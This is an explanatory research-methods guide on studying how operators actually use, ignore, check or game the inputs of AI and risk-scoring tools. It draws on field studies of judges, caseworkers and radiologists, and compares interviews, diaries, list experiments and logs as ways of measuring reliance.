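# How to observe the way operators actually work around AI tools

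## What do operators do with AI tools that official accounts leave out?

Observing how people work around AI tools means comparing the organisation's procedures with what people do with a tool's output on an ordinary day. The procedures may require staff to consult a risk score before deciding, enter data in a set form, or write down a reason for departing from a recommendation. Researchers who spend time in such workplaces find that some people ignore the score, while others check it against a source the procedures never mention or adjust the data until they get the score they want. The methods come mostly from safety research, ergonomics and the study of information systems, where researchers were comparing written procedures with actual work decades before AI tools arrived.

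An operator is a person whose job includes acting on, or supervising, what an AI tool produces, such as a radiologist, dispatcher, caseworker or pilot. The defendant or loan applicant whom the output concerns is not an operator, and neither is the manager who bought the tool, unless she also works from its outputs. A broad definition of the tool works best. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management, and counted any system in daily use whose output settles a decision or feeds into one, whether it uses machine learning, another algorithm or a set of rules. This definition includes the risk scores and scored questionnaires that researchers studied in much of the earlier fieldwork, which are simpler than current tools. People can ignore, check or game an output however the system computes it, though how often they do so may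 well differ between systems.

### Work-as-imagined and work-as-done

Hollnagel (2017), in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, defines work-as-imagined as the explicit or implicit assumptions people have about how work should be done, and work-as-done as how someone actually does it, in one case or routinely. He traces the pair to the French ergonomists Ombredane and Faverge (1955) and to early discussions of resilience engineering, a school of safety research that studies how work succeeds under changing conditions as well as how it fails. Steven Shorrock, quoted in the Hodges' Model blog post *Fallacies of Work as Imagined* (2019), gives the French terms as *le travail prescrit* and *le travail réalisé*. He adds work-as-disclosed, the account people give of their work. Interviewers collect this account, which may match neither the procedure nor the practice.

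Hollnagel attributes the gap to distance. People write procedures before the work happens and away from where it happens, using incomplete and partly outdated information, so they have to assume working conditions as well as actions. He does not treat the gap as a fault in itself, and would rather learn from it than force it closed. But Ashraf (2026) notes in *Performance Analysis Technique* that people have typically viewed departures from work-as-imagined as violations. Where organisations take that view, operators have a reason not to report departures.

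Official records are similarly removed from the actual work. The people who designed the override form, the usage dashboard and the audit checklist had to guess in advance which events would need a field, so there is no place to record events they didn't foresee.

### What counts as a workaround

In everyday speech any shortcut is a workaround, and researchers have used the word nearly as loosely. *Conceptualizing Workarounds* (Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk, 2019) reviewed 84 papers on information systems and found the word applied to quite different things. It also drew a narrower definition from the cases in those papers. *Workarounds in Information Systems Research*, a 2023 update with a third author, added 31 papers and found the same inconsistency. *Seeing the Signs of Workarounds* (Beerepoot, Lu and colleagues, 2021), a study of Dutch healthcare, restates the 2019 definition as four marks: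 a prescribed path, an obstacle that the user perceives on that path, an alternative that serves the same goal, and intent.

One of their own cases has all four. A hospital's handbook told nurses to screen patients for malnutrition after formal admission. Some staff screened patients after they arrived but before they were admitted, to take work off the ward nurses. The handbook was the path, the ward's workload was the obstacle, the patient still got screened, and the staff knowingly changed the order. An obstacle need not be a defect. Scanning barcodes before giving medication takes time, and a hospital may accept the delay because scanning reduces errors, but a nurse with too many patients still experiences it as an obstacle.

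A nurse who forgets to scan has made a mistake rather than worked around the system, because the omission was unintentional. Fraud and sabotage aren't workarounds either, because their goal is different. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk give the example of hospital employees who looked up the records of a wounded congresswoman for no medical reason. An earlier paper had called this an illegitimate workaround, but it wasn't a workaround, because no prescribed path led to that goal.

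A workaround can meet the definition whether it helps or harms. Of the papers covered by the 2019 review, three drew theoretical conclusions about bad consequences and three about good ones, including one paper that did both.

The review also sorts workarounds by whether people use the system differently from how its designers intended, bypass it, or use it as prescribed with something else alongside. Bypassing the system leaves information missing from it, unlike using something else alongside it. This is a little less true of AI tools, since a tool that automatically scores every case produces a complete set of scores even if nobody reads them.

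### Silent non-use

Silent non-use means not consulting the tool, or disregarding its output, without recording or reporting it. This is well documented in Pennsylvania's criminal courts, where the state introduced a Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument in 2020 to estimate the risk of reoffending. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), based on interviews with 23 judges and other court officials, found that judges overwhelmingly ignored it. They called it "a waste of time" and "a non-thing". The study attributes the non-use to how the system was organised: counties had different customs for pre-sentence reports, the sentencing commission had altered the instrument after years of resistance, and the information was poorly conveyed to judges.

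As the last of these explanations shows, silent non-use is not always a choice. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) reviews 22 studies of tools in use and cites one in which software generated medical histories that clinicians rarely received, because overworked nurses could not print and deliver them. The output went unused, but this was not a workaround because the clinicians had not chosen to ignore it.

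When operators don't use an AI tool's output and don't say so, the system still records an output followed by a decision, as it would for ordinary work. If the two agree, a reader of the record will tend to assume that the output led to the decision, although agreement by itself does not show use. If they disagree, an override field records this only if somebody fills it in. An observer in the room has to notice what doesn't happen, such as a window that stays closed or a printout nobody turns over. Operators' memories are a better source when ignoring the tool is a settled habit, as it was for the judges, but they can't help when the output never arrived.

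Sometimes the system itself shows that operators aren't following it. A crew member at a multinational chain told Lee and colleagues that someone came in to check whether staff were following the automated schedule, and nagged them "because it shows that we don't". The crew complied for a while and then went back to their own arrangement.

Cases where an operator reads the tool's output and then does what they already planned are harder to classify. Suppose a judge opens the report, sees "low risk" and passes the sentence she already had in mind. She used the tool if "high risk" would have made her stop and think, but disregarded it if nothing in the report could have swayed her. The log entry is the same either way, and she may not know the answer herself, so the safest entry in a researcher's notes is "consulted, effect unknown".

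### Informal checks

An informal check is one that an operator makes on the tool's output, though no procedure requires it and no system is built to record it. For example, a dispatcher might phone a crew to ask whether the road suggested by the routing software is open. There are fewer direct field accounts of informal checks than of the other two behaviours, and the nearest evidence is indirect. In Allegheny County, also in Pennsylvania, a risk score helps call workers decide which reports about children to investigate. For a time, a glitch produced wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined decisions from that period and found that workers appropriately overrode the tool in many of the affected cases.

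The data don't show whether the workers checked the score against the caller's account or the family's history. They may have, but a worker who never looked at the score and judged the call on its merits could have produced the same override.

System records usually miss the checks operators make outside the tool, such as phoning someone, opening a second browser window or asking a colleague. If the check confirms the output, the record shows only that the operator accepted it. An override appears only when the check fails, and even then the operator may not record what raised the doubt.

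These checks are easiest to notice in person, since people have to reach for something or speak to somebody. For *It Works Better When I Do That*, Clark, Owen and colleagues (2023) observed 12 sessions of two to three hours in NHS radiology departments to study how staff dictate reports with speech recognition. They noted the order in which a person loaded and examined a scan, the keyboard commands, and every telephone call and interruption. When asked beforehand how they write a report, most participants offered no specific structure, and one answered "I guess I do, in my head". Operators may likewise omit a check when describing their work because it no longer feels like a separate act.

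Some checks are older than the tool. A radiologist who has always compared a new scan with the previous one will keep doing so when software starts marking suspicious areas, and the comparison may now catch the software's errors as well. This is an informal check if she compares the old scan with the software's marks, but an existing habit if she would do exactly the same with the software switched off. Professional norms make this distinction harder to draw, since for the clinicians Lee and colleagues interviewed, evaluating the tool's output was already part of expected practice.

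### Input gaming

Input gaming is choosing or changing what goes into a tool to obtain or avoid a particular output. The clearest case comes from a child-welfare agency in a large Midwestern city in the United States. For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena and colleagues (2021) spent eight months there from August 2019, observing 55 team meetings and interviewing 20 staff. The agency used CANS (Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths) to assess foster children's mental health and also to calculate payments to foster parents, so whoever filled in the assessment could influence the payment. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) reports that inexperienced caseworkers learned from seasoned ones how to adjust the data for higher payments "without raising any red flags".

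Whether an altered entry counts as a workaround depends on the reason for it. Caseworkers altered entries because good foster homes were scarce, the basic rate was too low, and a higher payment could keep a placement from breaking down. A stable placement is the agency's own goal, so this fits the four marks of a workaround. But caseworkers also described money as a motive in its own right, with some foster parents running foster care like a business. That is closer to a case that Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk exclude, in which doctors choose diagnosis codes by what the codes pay. The 2023 study describes the practice as gamification but treats "repair work" as the better term, because caseworkers were doing extra work to fix a disruption that the algorithm had caused.

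An auditor who recalculates a gamed score will get the same result, because the output follows correctly from the inputs. The system holds a complete, well-formed entry, plus earlier versions if it keeps an edit history. An observer sees someone filling in a form, but may overhear colleagues coaching each other. The operator remembers what she did, but has more reason to keep quiet about it than about the other two behaviours.

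A loan officer who fixes a mistyped income and reruns the application can look identical to one who inflates the figure, and both change the outcome. One banker in the 2026 interviews asked about a denied application, "Which levers do I need to pull?" The answer might be sound advice to the customer about repaying a debt, or a change that only makes the form look better.

Polish job centres show how hard it can be to tell translation from gaming. From 2014 to 2019, their staff put a set of questions to each unemployed person. According to GISWatch, a series of civil-society reports on digital rights, the software gave each entry a score from 0 to 8 and sorted people into three profiles that determined what help they could apply for. One question, about obstacles to taking up work, had 22 possible answers, but neither homelessness nor a criminal record was among them. Sztandar-Sztanderska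 and Zieleńska (2018), in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, found counsellors ticking the nearest answer, such as "too much competition" for a homeless person whom employers would reject for having no address. This is closer to translation than to gaming. Other counsellors made sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile, the one "distant from the labour market", whatever the automated score. If they did so by changing answers, it was input gaming; if they changed the profile afterwards, it was an override. Translation and input gaming differ in whether the operator picked an answer because it was the truest one available or because of the output it would produce, but the stored answer is the same either way.

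### Existence, frequency and reason

A method can establish that a behaviour exists, how often it occurs, or why people do it, but evidence for one is seldom evidence for the others. The Dutch malnutrition case needed different sources for each. Beerepoot and colleagues had found 51 workarounds through interviews and observation in five care organisations, so they knew what to look for in a sixth. There they wrote a rule to find patients screened after arrival but before admission, and applied it to time-stamped records of 33,613 cases. One such patient arrived at 15:39, was screened at 15:48 and was admitted at 18:24. The rule could count early screenings but not explain them, so the researchers went back to nurses, who said that screening early saved time.

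Most of the studies above do not provide all three. The Pennsylvania interviews show that judges ignored the instrument and largely explain why, but "overwhelmingly" describes the people interviewed, not the share of sentences in which judges ignored it. The child-welfare fieldwork also gives good evidence of workers' reasons but does not count altered assessments. In Allegheny County, researchers can count decisions from the data but have to infer the workers' reasoning. Polish records show that 69 per cent of the profiling interviews in 2015 took four minutes at most, or no more than 15 seconds a question, so staff probably did not ask every question aloud. The timings do not show which questions they skipped, or why.

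Five methods are common. In an interview, a researcher asks operators to describe their work, and often to demonstrate it. In a diary study, participants record their own actions over days or weeks, at or near the time they happen. In shadowing, a researcher follows one operator through ordinary work and notes what that person does and says. In an observation audit, trained observers watch a sample of normal work and record it on a standard form; the model is the airlines' Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), whose observers ride in the cockpit on ordinary flights. Log analysis starts with the interaction log, a system's time-stamped record of what its users did.

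## How far can operators' own accounts of their reliance be trusted?

Interviews and diaries depend on what operators say about themselves, and even researchers who watch people work end up asking them what they were thinking. Reliance is the extent to which a decision depends on the tool's output rather than just agreeing with it, and it is hard to report. The operator has to remember when she consulted the tool, be willing to talk about it, and know what difference the output made. She can fail at any one of these alone, and the resulting errors don't all bias her answer in the same direction.

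Most of the research that checks people's accounts against a record concerns how much they use a technology. Many of the participants are students or paid survey-takers, and little of the research concerns operators. How much someone uses a tool also doesn't show how much they rely on it. A radiologist may look at the software's marks on every scan and never change her reading because of them. The research is therefore better evidence of how well people remember their use and how candidly they report it than of how much a tool influences their decisions.

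### Forgetting frequent small acts

A caseworker who glances at a risk score thirty times a day doesn't remember each glance separately. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) explains that people have particular trouble recalling behaviour that is frequent and built into the rest of their lives, because they can't easily tell one instance from the next. If asked how often they do it, they have to estimate. Forgetting instances lowers the estimate, but reasoning from one busy day may well make it too high.

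Parry and colleagues gathered studies that had both asked people about their use of digital media and logged it. Across 66 comparisons, with a combined sample of 52,007, the correlation between reported and logged use was 0.38, so logged use accounts for only about a seventh of the variation in reported use (0.38 squared is about 0.14). For 49 comparisons, they could also compare the average reported use with the average logged use. Three of the reported averages were within 5 per cent of the log, 23 were too high and 23 were too low. An employer therefore can't correct staff's reports by adjusting them by a fixed percentage.

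People tended to overreport how long they used a medium and underreport how often, though the difference between the two kinds of report narrowly missed statistical significance. If the pattern holds for AI tools, answers to "How long do you spend with it?" and "How often do you check it?" would err in opposite directions. Several of the studies also found that accuracy depended on how much a person used the medium, so comparisons of heavy and light users could be distorted even if the overall average were right. The logs are imperfect too, since some trackers count background activity as use. Nearly all the comparisons concerned phones or social media, so applying them to risk scores or diagnostic software is an extrapolation.

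People are much better at reporting distinct events. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) cites five decades of Norwegian election surveys linked to the turnout register, in which answers matched records 96 per cent of the time, more than in most comparable studies. A vote is a single act on a known date. Operators can probably report the afternoon when the tool gave every patient the same score far better than they can count routine checks.

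*Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use* (Voncken, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared survey answers with ChatGPT histories that users had donated. The surveys gave a workable indication of how much people used ChatGPT but easily missed short, iterative or more technical exchanges. The thesis compared groups rather than matching each person's answers to their own history, so it can't show that any particular person misreported. Still, many informal checks, such as asking a tool the same question twice to see whether the answer changes, resemble the exchanges that surveys miss.

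Researchers can also avoid the memory problem by reading people's browsing histories. PsyPost's *Most people rarely use AI* describes a study that did this because its researchers considered self-reports of AI use unreliable. A browsing history shows that someone visited a chatbot's website, but not what they did with the answer, and it doesn't cover AI built into a hospital's or bank's own software.

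### Answers that lean towards the norm

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. Bursztyn and colleagues define it as a systematic gap between a person's true answer and the one she gives when she expects others to judge it against a norm, meaning what she believes people like her think one ought to say. They distinguish three motives for answering untruthfully: fear of material consequences such as losing a job, worry about what others will think, and reluctance to admit something even to oneself.

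Because of this bias, when researchers check answers against individual records, they find that many people who did something disapproved of deny it, while few people falsely admit to it. In a study of Ugandan businesses that Bursztyn and colleagues discuss, 85 per cent of tax evaders denied evading when researchers asked them directly. About 5 per cent of the firms that admitted evading had not done so. The pattern reverses for approved behaviour such as voting, which people more often falsely claim than falsely deny.

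If operators answer similarly, an admission deserves more weight than a denial. The Midwestern caseworkers who described adjusting assessments to raise payments had little reason to invent the practice. If they had all said that nobody did this, that would have been weak evidence that it didn't happen.

Workplaces differ in whether they encourage AI use, so operators' accounts of their reliance can be biased in either direction. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), the economist Alex Imas agreed that employees whose firm encourages AI may over-report their use because they think they ought to use it more than they do. A caseworker might claim to consult a score that her manager promoted, even though she never opens it. Professional pride can instead lead operators to under-report. The judges who told interviewers that they ignored Pennsylvania's risk instrument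 may have been telling the truth, but that answer was easy to give because it presented them as people who make up their own minds.

Operators will probably under-report input gaming almost everywhere. They may exaggerate their informal checks where checking looks conscientious, and not mention them where checking looks like wasted time or distrust of an expensive system.

The way researchers ask also affects the answers. For Norway's 2019 local elections, researchers randomly assigned people to a telephone or a web interview. Over-reporting of voting was 4.2 per cent by telephone and 2.8 per cent on the web, while under-reporting was 0.3 per cent in both. The difference in over-reporting is small, but a voter has much less at stake than an employee answering her employer's survey. A promise of anonymity may not reassure her. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a finding that postcode, sex and date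 of birth are enough to identify 87 per cent of the US population. In a team of twelve, job title and years of service might be enough to identify someone.

### Not knowing what the output changed

Suppose a radiologist sees the software's marks on a scan and then reports a nodule in one of the marked areas. She can't tell from memory whether she would have found it unaided, because she never read the scan without the marks. She can only give a plausible account, which could be wrong in either direction. She may understate the tool's influence if she thinks of herself as independent, or credit the tool with a finding she would have made anyway if it has a good reputation. Confidentiality doesn't reduce this error, because she isn't hiding anything.

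The closest experimental evidence is about whether people choose to use AI at all. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered studies with a total of 2,691 US adults, recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. The tasks were small, such as naming an Olympic medallist, finding a spelling mistake or adding 27 and 56. One group said for each task whether they would prefer to do it on their own or with an AI model. Another group did the tasks, with a chatbot available below the answer box.

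The first group chose AI for 33 per cent of the tasks, and the second used it for 47 per cent. On the easier versions, the figures were 20 and 38 per cent. The contrast was greatest on five tasks, including the addition. About 2 per cent of people said they would want AI for these tasks, but between 21 and 54 per cent of those who did them prompted the chatbot.

Yu and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much they use AI, but their design supports a weaker claim. The two figures come from separate samples, so that stating a preference wouldn't affect what people then did. As the researchers acknowledge, this means they can't show that any individual misjudged their own use. They also asked people what they preferred to do, not what they expected to do. Someone may sincerely prefer to do a sum unaided and still type it into a prompt box on the page. A single prompt counted as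 use, even if the participant was only curious or wanted to check their own answer, so the 47 per cent is a rate of consultation, not of reliance. An interviewer who asks operators what they generally prefer to do should expect a similar difference between their answers and what they do on an ordinary shift.

In the second study, people expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds a task, but it saved 7.5, a difference the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. People predicted their unaided time fairly accurately, at 99 seconds against an actual 93.7, but they expected tasks with AI to take 43.3 seconds when they took 86.2. Writing the prompt alone took almost 49 seconds on average. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, but a newer model would not by itself make people type their prompts faster.

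Practice didn't correct the belief. In the third study, people who had just completed two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5 per cent of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7 per cent for those who had worked alone. The people who had used AI were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. Yu and colleagues cite a similar result from a trial by Becker and colleagues, in which AI assistance lengthened professional software developers' coding time by 19 per cent, contrary to expectations. These errors concern the tool's benefit rather than its influence on a judgement, but they suggest that when staff are asked how much time a tool saves, their answers may reflect its reputation more than their own experience.

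### Students and their peers

Surveys of AI use can disagree by up to 40 percentage points within the same setting. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI Use*, suspected that shame was part of the reason. In the winter of 2024–25 they asked 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago about their own AI use and their peers'. About 60 per cent said they used AI themselves, but students put the figure for their peers at about 90 per cent. Imas told Chicago Booth Review that the most common answer for students' own use was zero to one day a week, and that the median answer for their peers was four to five days.

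This technique, called indirect questioning, assumes that people will say their friends do something that they would rather not admit to doing themselves. The University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use* explains that respondents and their peers belong to the same population, so the two figures should estimate the same quantity and be much closer together. The researchers then described the gap to a separate group of 98 undergraduates and asked what caused it. Many answered that students were ashamed or didn't want to seem incapable of the work. *Underreporting of AI Use* concludes that social desirability bias is a key cause of the gap. Imas puts the true figure close to 90 per cent, though he acknowledges that the team had no record of actual use to check it against.

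Another possible explanation, which The Hechinger Report notes the researchers raise themselves, is that students overestimate how much their peers use AI. Students hear each other talk about ChatGPT and see it open on laptops, but they don't notice when someone writes an essay without it. Public-health researchers have often found that students overestimate how much their peers drink, take drugs or have casual sex. The follow-up survey can't show which explanation is right, because it collected students' theories about other students. One respondent suggested that only a small portion of students actually rely on chatbots for coursework, and that this leads some others to assume that most do.

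The wording may also explain some of the gap. According to The Hechinger Report, 90 per cent of respondents said they believed that the average student on campus used AI. If 60 per cent of students really do, the average student is a user and those respondents are right. The two percentages would then measure different things, and the difference between them wouldn't show how much students under-report their use. The gap in days per week doesn't have this problem, so it still needs explaining, either by shame or by mistaken beliefs about other students.

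Asking operators about their colleagues should work best where they can see each other work. Bursztyn and colleagues advise using such questions for a well-defined, familiar and fairly uniform group, and warn that in some settings people systematically misperceive what their peers do. For example, six dispatchers who share a control room have watched each other use the routing software for years, while a judge who reads reports alone in chambers knows mostly from hearsay how other judges use theirs.

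### The list experiment

A list experiment lets people admit to something without revealing who did it. Suppose an agency wants to know how many of its 200 caseworkers have ever changed an entry to get a different score. It divides them at random into two groups of 100. The first group receives three harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work," "I have worked in another county" and "I took a call during lunch this week." The second receives the same three and a fourth, "I have changed an entry to get a different score." Each caseworker reports only how many of the statements are true of her.

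Suppose the first group's average is 1.4 and the second's is 1.7. Because the agency assigned people at random, the harmless statements should contribute about 1.4 in both groups. The remaining 0.3 means that the fourth statement is true for an estimated 30 per cent of caseworkers. The agency can't tell whether a particular caseworker who answered "two" was counting that statement.

This protection makes the estimate much less precise. If the individual counts have a standard deviation of about 0.9, the margin of error on that 30 per cent is roughly 25 points, so the true share could be anywhere from 5 to 55 per cent. A direct question to all 200 would have a margin of about 6 points, provided they told the truth. The agency would need about 3,000 caseworkers to match that with lists. The estimate is also valid only if people count the fourth statement honestly and its presence doesn't change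 how they count the other three. A caseworker for whom all four statements are true has no protection, because answering "four" reveals that the fourth is true of her.

Researchers can recover some precision with a double list experiment, in which everyone receives two lists, one of which includes the sensitive statement. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, used this design in July 2026 to ask Prolific participants whether they had ever used an AI tool to help complete a study. They asked 504 people directly and gave double lists to another 1,996. They note that the statement didn't specify whether the use had broken the study's rules, so it measures any AI assistance rather than misconduct.

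The same ambiguity affects work on cheating. A list experiment on generative AI use in UK universities estimated cheating at 22 per cent in 2023/24, but the uses that students described were not always clearly cheating. The caseworkers' fourth statement is also ambiguous, because it would be true even of someone who had corrected a typing error and wanted the score to reflect it.

List experiments generally produce higher figures for sensitive behaviour than direct questions do, but the additional admissions could be mistakes. Checking this requires knowing what each respondent actually did, and Bursztyn and colleagues found only two studies that tested list experiments in this way. In both, the list was less accurate than the direct question. Among the Ugandan businesses, about 5 per cent of reports of tax evasion were false with direct questions, compared with about 18 per cent with lists.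 The researchers attributed the increase to the complexity of the task and to misunderstanding. In the other study, on voter turnout, respondents seem to have given a reasonable-sounding number without working through the statements. Direct questions did poorly in Uganda too, because they missed many evaders.

Randomised response, an older technique, uses chance to hide individual answers. Each caseworker tosses a coin in private, answers truthfully if it lands heads and says "yes" if it lands tails. If 40 out of 100 say "no", they must all have tossed heads. About 50 people will have tossed heads, so about 10 of them, or 20 per cent, truthfully answered "yes". This estimate is reliable only if people trust the procedure. In experiments that Bursztyn and colleagues cite, more than 79 per cent of participants said they fully understood the instructions, but fewer than 23 per cent trusted the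 technique to keep them anonymous. An elaborate procedure can also alert people that the question is sensitive. Neither technique can detect the score's influence on an operator who never noticed it or doesn't want to admit it to herself.

### What an operator's statement requires

*Academics and Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 214 university teachers who use generative AI in their work. It relied mainly on practical questions, on the grounds that direct ones such as "Is AI necessary?" invite cautious or agreeable answers, especially where the institution's policy is unsettled. Only people who said they had used AI for work could take part, so the survey can't show how many others conceal their use. It also had no logs to compare with the answers.

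None of the comparisons between reports and records described here tests an operator's stated reliance against her decisions. Even so, some statements are easier to believe than others. "I never open the score" describes a settled habit, which she can report without counting anything, and a log of page views could confirm it. "I always check it against the file" is harder to accept, because it covers hundreds of small acts and makes her look careful. A diary entry written minutes after the decision would help her remember what she did, but she might still exaggerate to look careful.

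An operator who says an AI tool doesn't influence her would need to know what she would have decided without it. She may be sincere and still have no way of knowing. Testing her claim requires evidence of how her decisions change when the tool's output changes or is absent.

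## What can interviews and diaries find, and how should they be designed?

Interviews and diaries work better when they cover one decision rather than general habits. An operator who is asked "How often do you check the tool?" will give an estimate, which may well be flattering. If the interviewer says "Tell me about the last case you closed," she has to remember a specific event. She can still distort the account, but it has to fit a particular client, time and screen, and the interviewer can keep asking what happened next.

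A single case doesn't show how common a behaviour is. Operators who choose the case themselves also tend to pick one that was memorable or reflects well on them, so it is safer to ask for the most recent one. That case will usually be routine, but so are most of the occasions when an operator ignores a tool or glances at a second source.

### Going through one incident

The psychologist John Flanagan set out the critical incident technique in 1954, based on wartime research into military flying. He defined an incident as something a person did whose purpose and effects are clear enough for others to judge whether it helped. The researcher first states the aim of the work being studied, such as deciding which reports of neglect need a visit, then specifies which incidents count and who can report them. For each incident, she asks what led up to it, what the person did and what came of it.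 If a caseworker says that people skip the score on busy nights, she asks about one such night. She then sorts the accounts into categories drawn from them and interprets the result, noting whose incidents are missing.

Studies often borrow only the opening question from Flanagan's technique. In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026), one staff member at a software company held video calls with colleagues in 11 teams between July and September 2026, producing 98 scored records. The questionnaire asked about a recent concrete task, an idea Verì credits to Flanagan without claiming to have applied the whole technique. Most forms had 14 to 16 core items and the calls lasted 10 to 30 minutes, which leaves roughly 40 seconds to two minutes per item. The interviewer typed notes, sometimes paraphrasing, and didn't record the calls. One note describes someone informally checking one AI model's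 output with another, but it doesn't establish whether this made the work more accurate. A few more minutes on that case might have shown what prompted the check and whether it caught any errors.

The critical decision method examines fewer cases in more detail. Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Donald MacGregor described it in 1989, after research on how fire commanders made decisions. The interviewer takes the operator through the same incident several times, usually four.

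Suppose an ambulance dispatcher departed from the route her software proposed. She first tells the story without interruption. The software suggested the bridge, but she sent the crew by the ring road. She and the interviewer then draw up a timeline and find two minutes between the suggestion and the dispatch, and she remembers phoning another crew near the river. On the third pass, the interviewer stops at each decision and asks what she could see, what worried her and what else she considered. She explains that the bridge floods after heavy rain. Finally, the interviewer poses hypotheticals, such as whether she would have phoned on a dry morning and what a new dispatcher would have done.

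The phone call came up only because there was a gap in the timeline to explain. Her answers to the last questions are guesses about herself, so they are weaker evidence than the timeline. The method also needs an incident that the operator can say something about. A caseworker who closed forty routine reports last week may have little to say about any of them, but a researcher who studies only hard cases will overestimate how much thought operators give to the tool.

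### Using the operator's own records

A case file, an interaction log or a screen recording can help an operator remember a routine decision. The researcher picks several cases from the past few days, ideally at random, including some where the operator's decision agreed with the tool's output and some where it didn't. She first asks the operator to describe each case without the record, because the record can supply details the operator doesn't actually remember. They then go through the record together, stopping where the output appeared or an entry changed. At each stop she asks "What were you doing here?" rather than "Why did you ignore this?" If she knows how the case turned out, she doesn't say so until the end, because a radiologist who learns that the patient had cancer may remember the scan differently.

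This gives the interviewer gaps to ask about, such as four minutes in which nobody touched the keyboard. But an operator looking at the screen can work out a sensible reason for what she did and sincerely report it as her reason at the time. The interview can also feel like an investigation. Asking a caseworker why an answer changed twice before she submitted the form is a direct way to learn about input gaming, but if she thinks her manager will see the transcript, she may say she mistyped.

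### Weak and strong questions

| Behaviour | Weak question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| Silent non-use | Do you use the risk score? | In the last report you closed, when did you see the score, if at all, and what had you decided by then? |
| Informal check | Do you verify the tool's output? | In that case, what else did you look at, or whom did you speak to, before you acted? |
| Input gaming | Have you ever manipulated data to change a score? | When did a score last seem wrong for a client? What could you do about it, and what did you do? |

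Each weak question has an answer that the employer would plainly prefer. The stronger question about non-use presents not looking as an ordinary possibility, and it also establishes whether the operator had made up her mind before she looked. The question about checks avoids the word "verify" because she may not think of a phone call as verification. It will also bring up habits older than the tool, so the interviewer should ask whether she would have made the phone call without the tool.

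Input gaming is harder to ask about. If the interviewer starts with the operator's problem, the operator can describe correcting an error, appealing to a supervisor or trying another answer without first having to call it gaming. A useful follow-up is to ask what she would tell a new colleague about filling in the form, although her answer may describe other people's practice more than her own. The interviewer shouldn't say that everybody adjusts the answers, because that encourages her to agree.

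People can be ashamed of using an AI tool as well as of avoiding one. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) reports 16 interviews across medicine, law, journalism and the public sector. One participant from the legal field said it was now "a little shameful" to use ChatGPT for legal work. A lawyer who thinks so may well deny using it if the interviewer opens by asking whether she does, but may mention it when describing how she prepared a particular document.

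Answer scales can hide non-use too. The frequency scale in the software company's forms ran from 0 to 5, and 0 meant "Rarely", so someone who never used AI could not report that. Eleven of the 65 people who answered the standard forms scored 0, and some of them may never have used AI.

### Interviews in hospitals and utilities

Interviews can explain a decision that looks straightforward in the record. Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, studied five sites in a trial of AI for detecting possible lung cancer on chest X-rays. They held 34 staff interviews between September 2022 and January 2024, 11 before the software arrived and 23 after. Radiographers tended to go along with the software when it marked an abnormality, even if they suspected a false alarm, because they were still responsible for the report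 and agreeing seemed less risky.

The interviews suggest that radiographers sometimes agreed with the software to protect themselves rather than because they were confident in it, and a log would record both as agreement. The software dates from before 2025, but a newer version wouldn't remove this motive as long as radiographers remain accountable for what they sign. Stavropoulou and colleagues don't say how many radiographers or scans this involved, and they acknowledge that they interviewed staff rather than observing them at work. They also wanted to interview people at two sites that had pulled out before deployment, but their ethics approval covered only sites that went ahead. Researchers studying why a tool goes unused should therefore seek permission to interview people who turned it down.

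The choice of interviewees matters just as much in *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 32 leaders from 27 Australian organisations that run communications, energy, and water and sewerage services. The interviews took place between December 2025 and April 2026 and were about shadow AI, meaning staff's use of AI tools outside the organisation's controls. Leaders from all but one organisation described it as common, and one leader estimated it at "close to 80 or 90% of people".

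That percentage is a guess about other people, but the leaders could speak with more authority about the causes. They said that public chatbots saved time on drafting and summarising, that approved tools arrived late, and that executives' enthusiasm made experimenting seem permissible. One said that five-year planning cycles left little room for a new technology, and another that some of the organisation's databases dated from the 1980s. An organisation can act on such reasons without knowing how many people they apply to.

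The leaders also reported no unsanctioned use of AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. This is weak evidence that there was none, since one leader said staff were building their own AI systems for searching documents and managers didn't find out until the staff wanted to share them. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues accept that their design may under-represent frontline practice. A researcher would need to ask control-room operators themselves to find out what they do with chatbots on their own phones.

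### When to make a diary entry

Researchers can ask for diary entries at fixed times, after a defined event or when a random signal arrives. Fixed times, such as the end of each shift, are easy to plan around, but the operator has to remember everything since the last entry. An entry straight after an event relies less on memory, provided the operator notices the event and has a minute to write. Random signals sample moments that operators didn't choose, so they are good for estimating how operators divide their time, but they are poor at recording brief acts. If 20 operators each answer five signals a day for ten days, the researcher samples 1,000 moments. If each operator spends two minutes of an eight-hour shift on informal checks, only about four of those moments will fall during one. A signal can also interrupt a dispatcher during an emergency call.

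Frequent diary entries don't necessarily capture behaviour as it happens. Brody, Schwindt and colleagues texted students at two American medical schools every three days for 21 days, each time asking about the past 72 hours. Their paper, *AI Tool Use Among Osteopathic Medical Students*, published in September 2026, describes this diary as capturing real-time use. Students reported an average of 185.6 minutes of study per entry, 35.8 of them (19 per cent) with AI. Over three days, that is about an hour of study a day, which seems low for medical students, so some may have reported only a single day or session.

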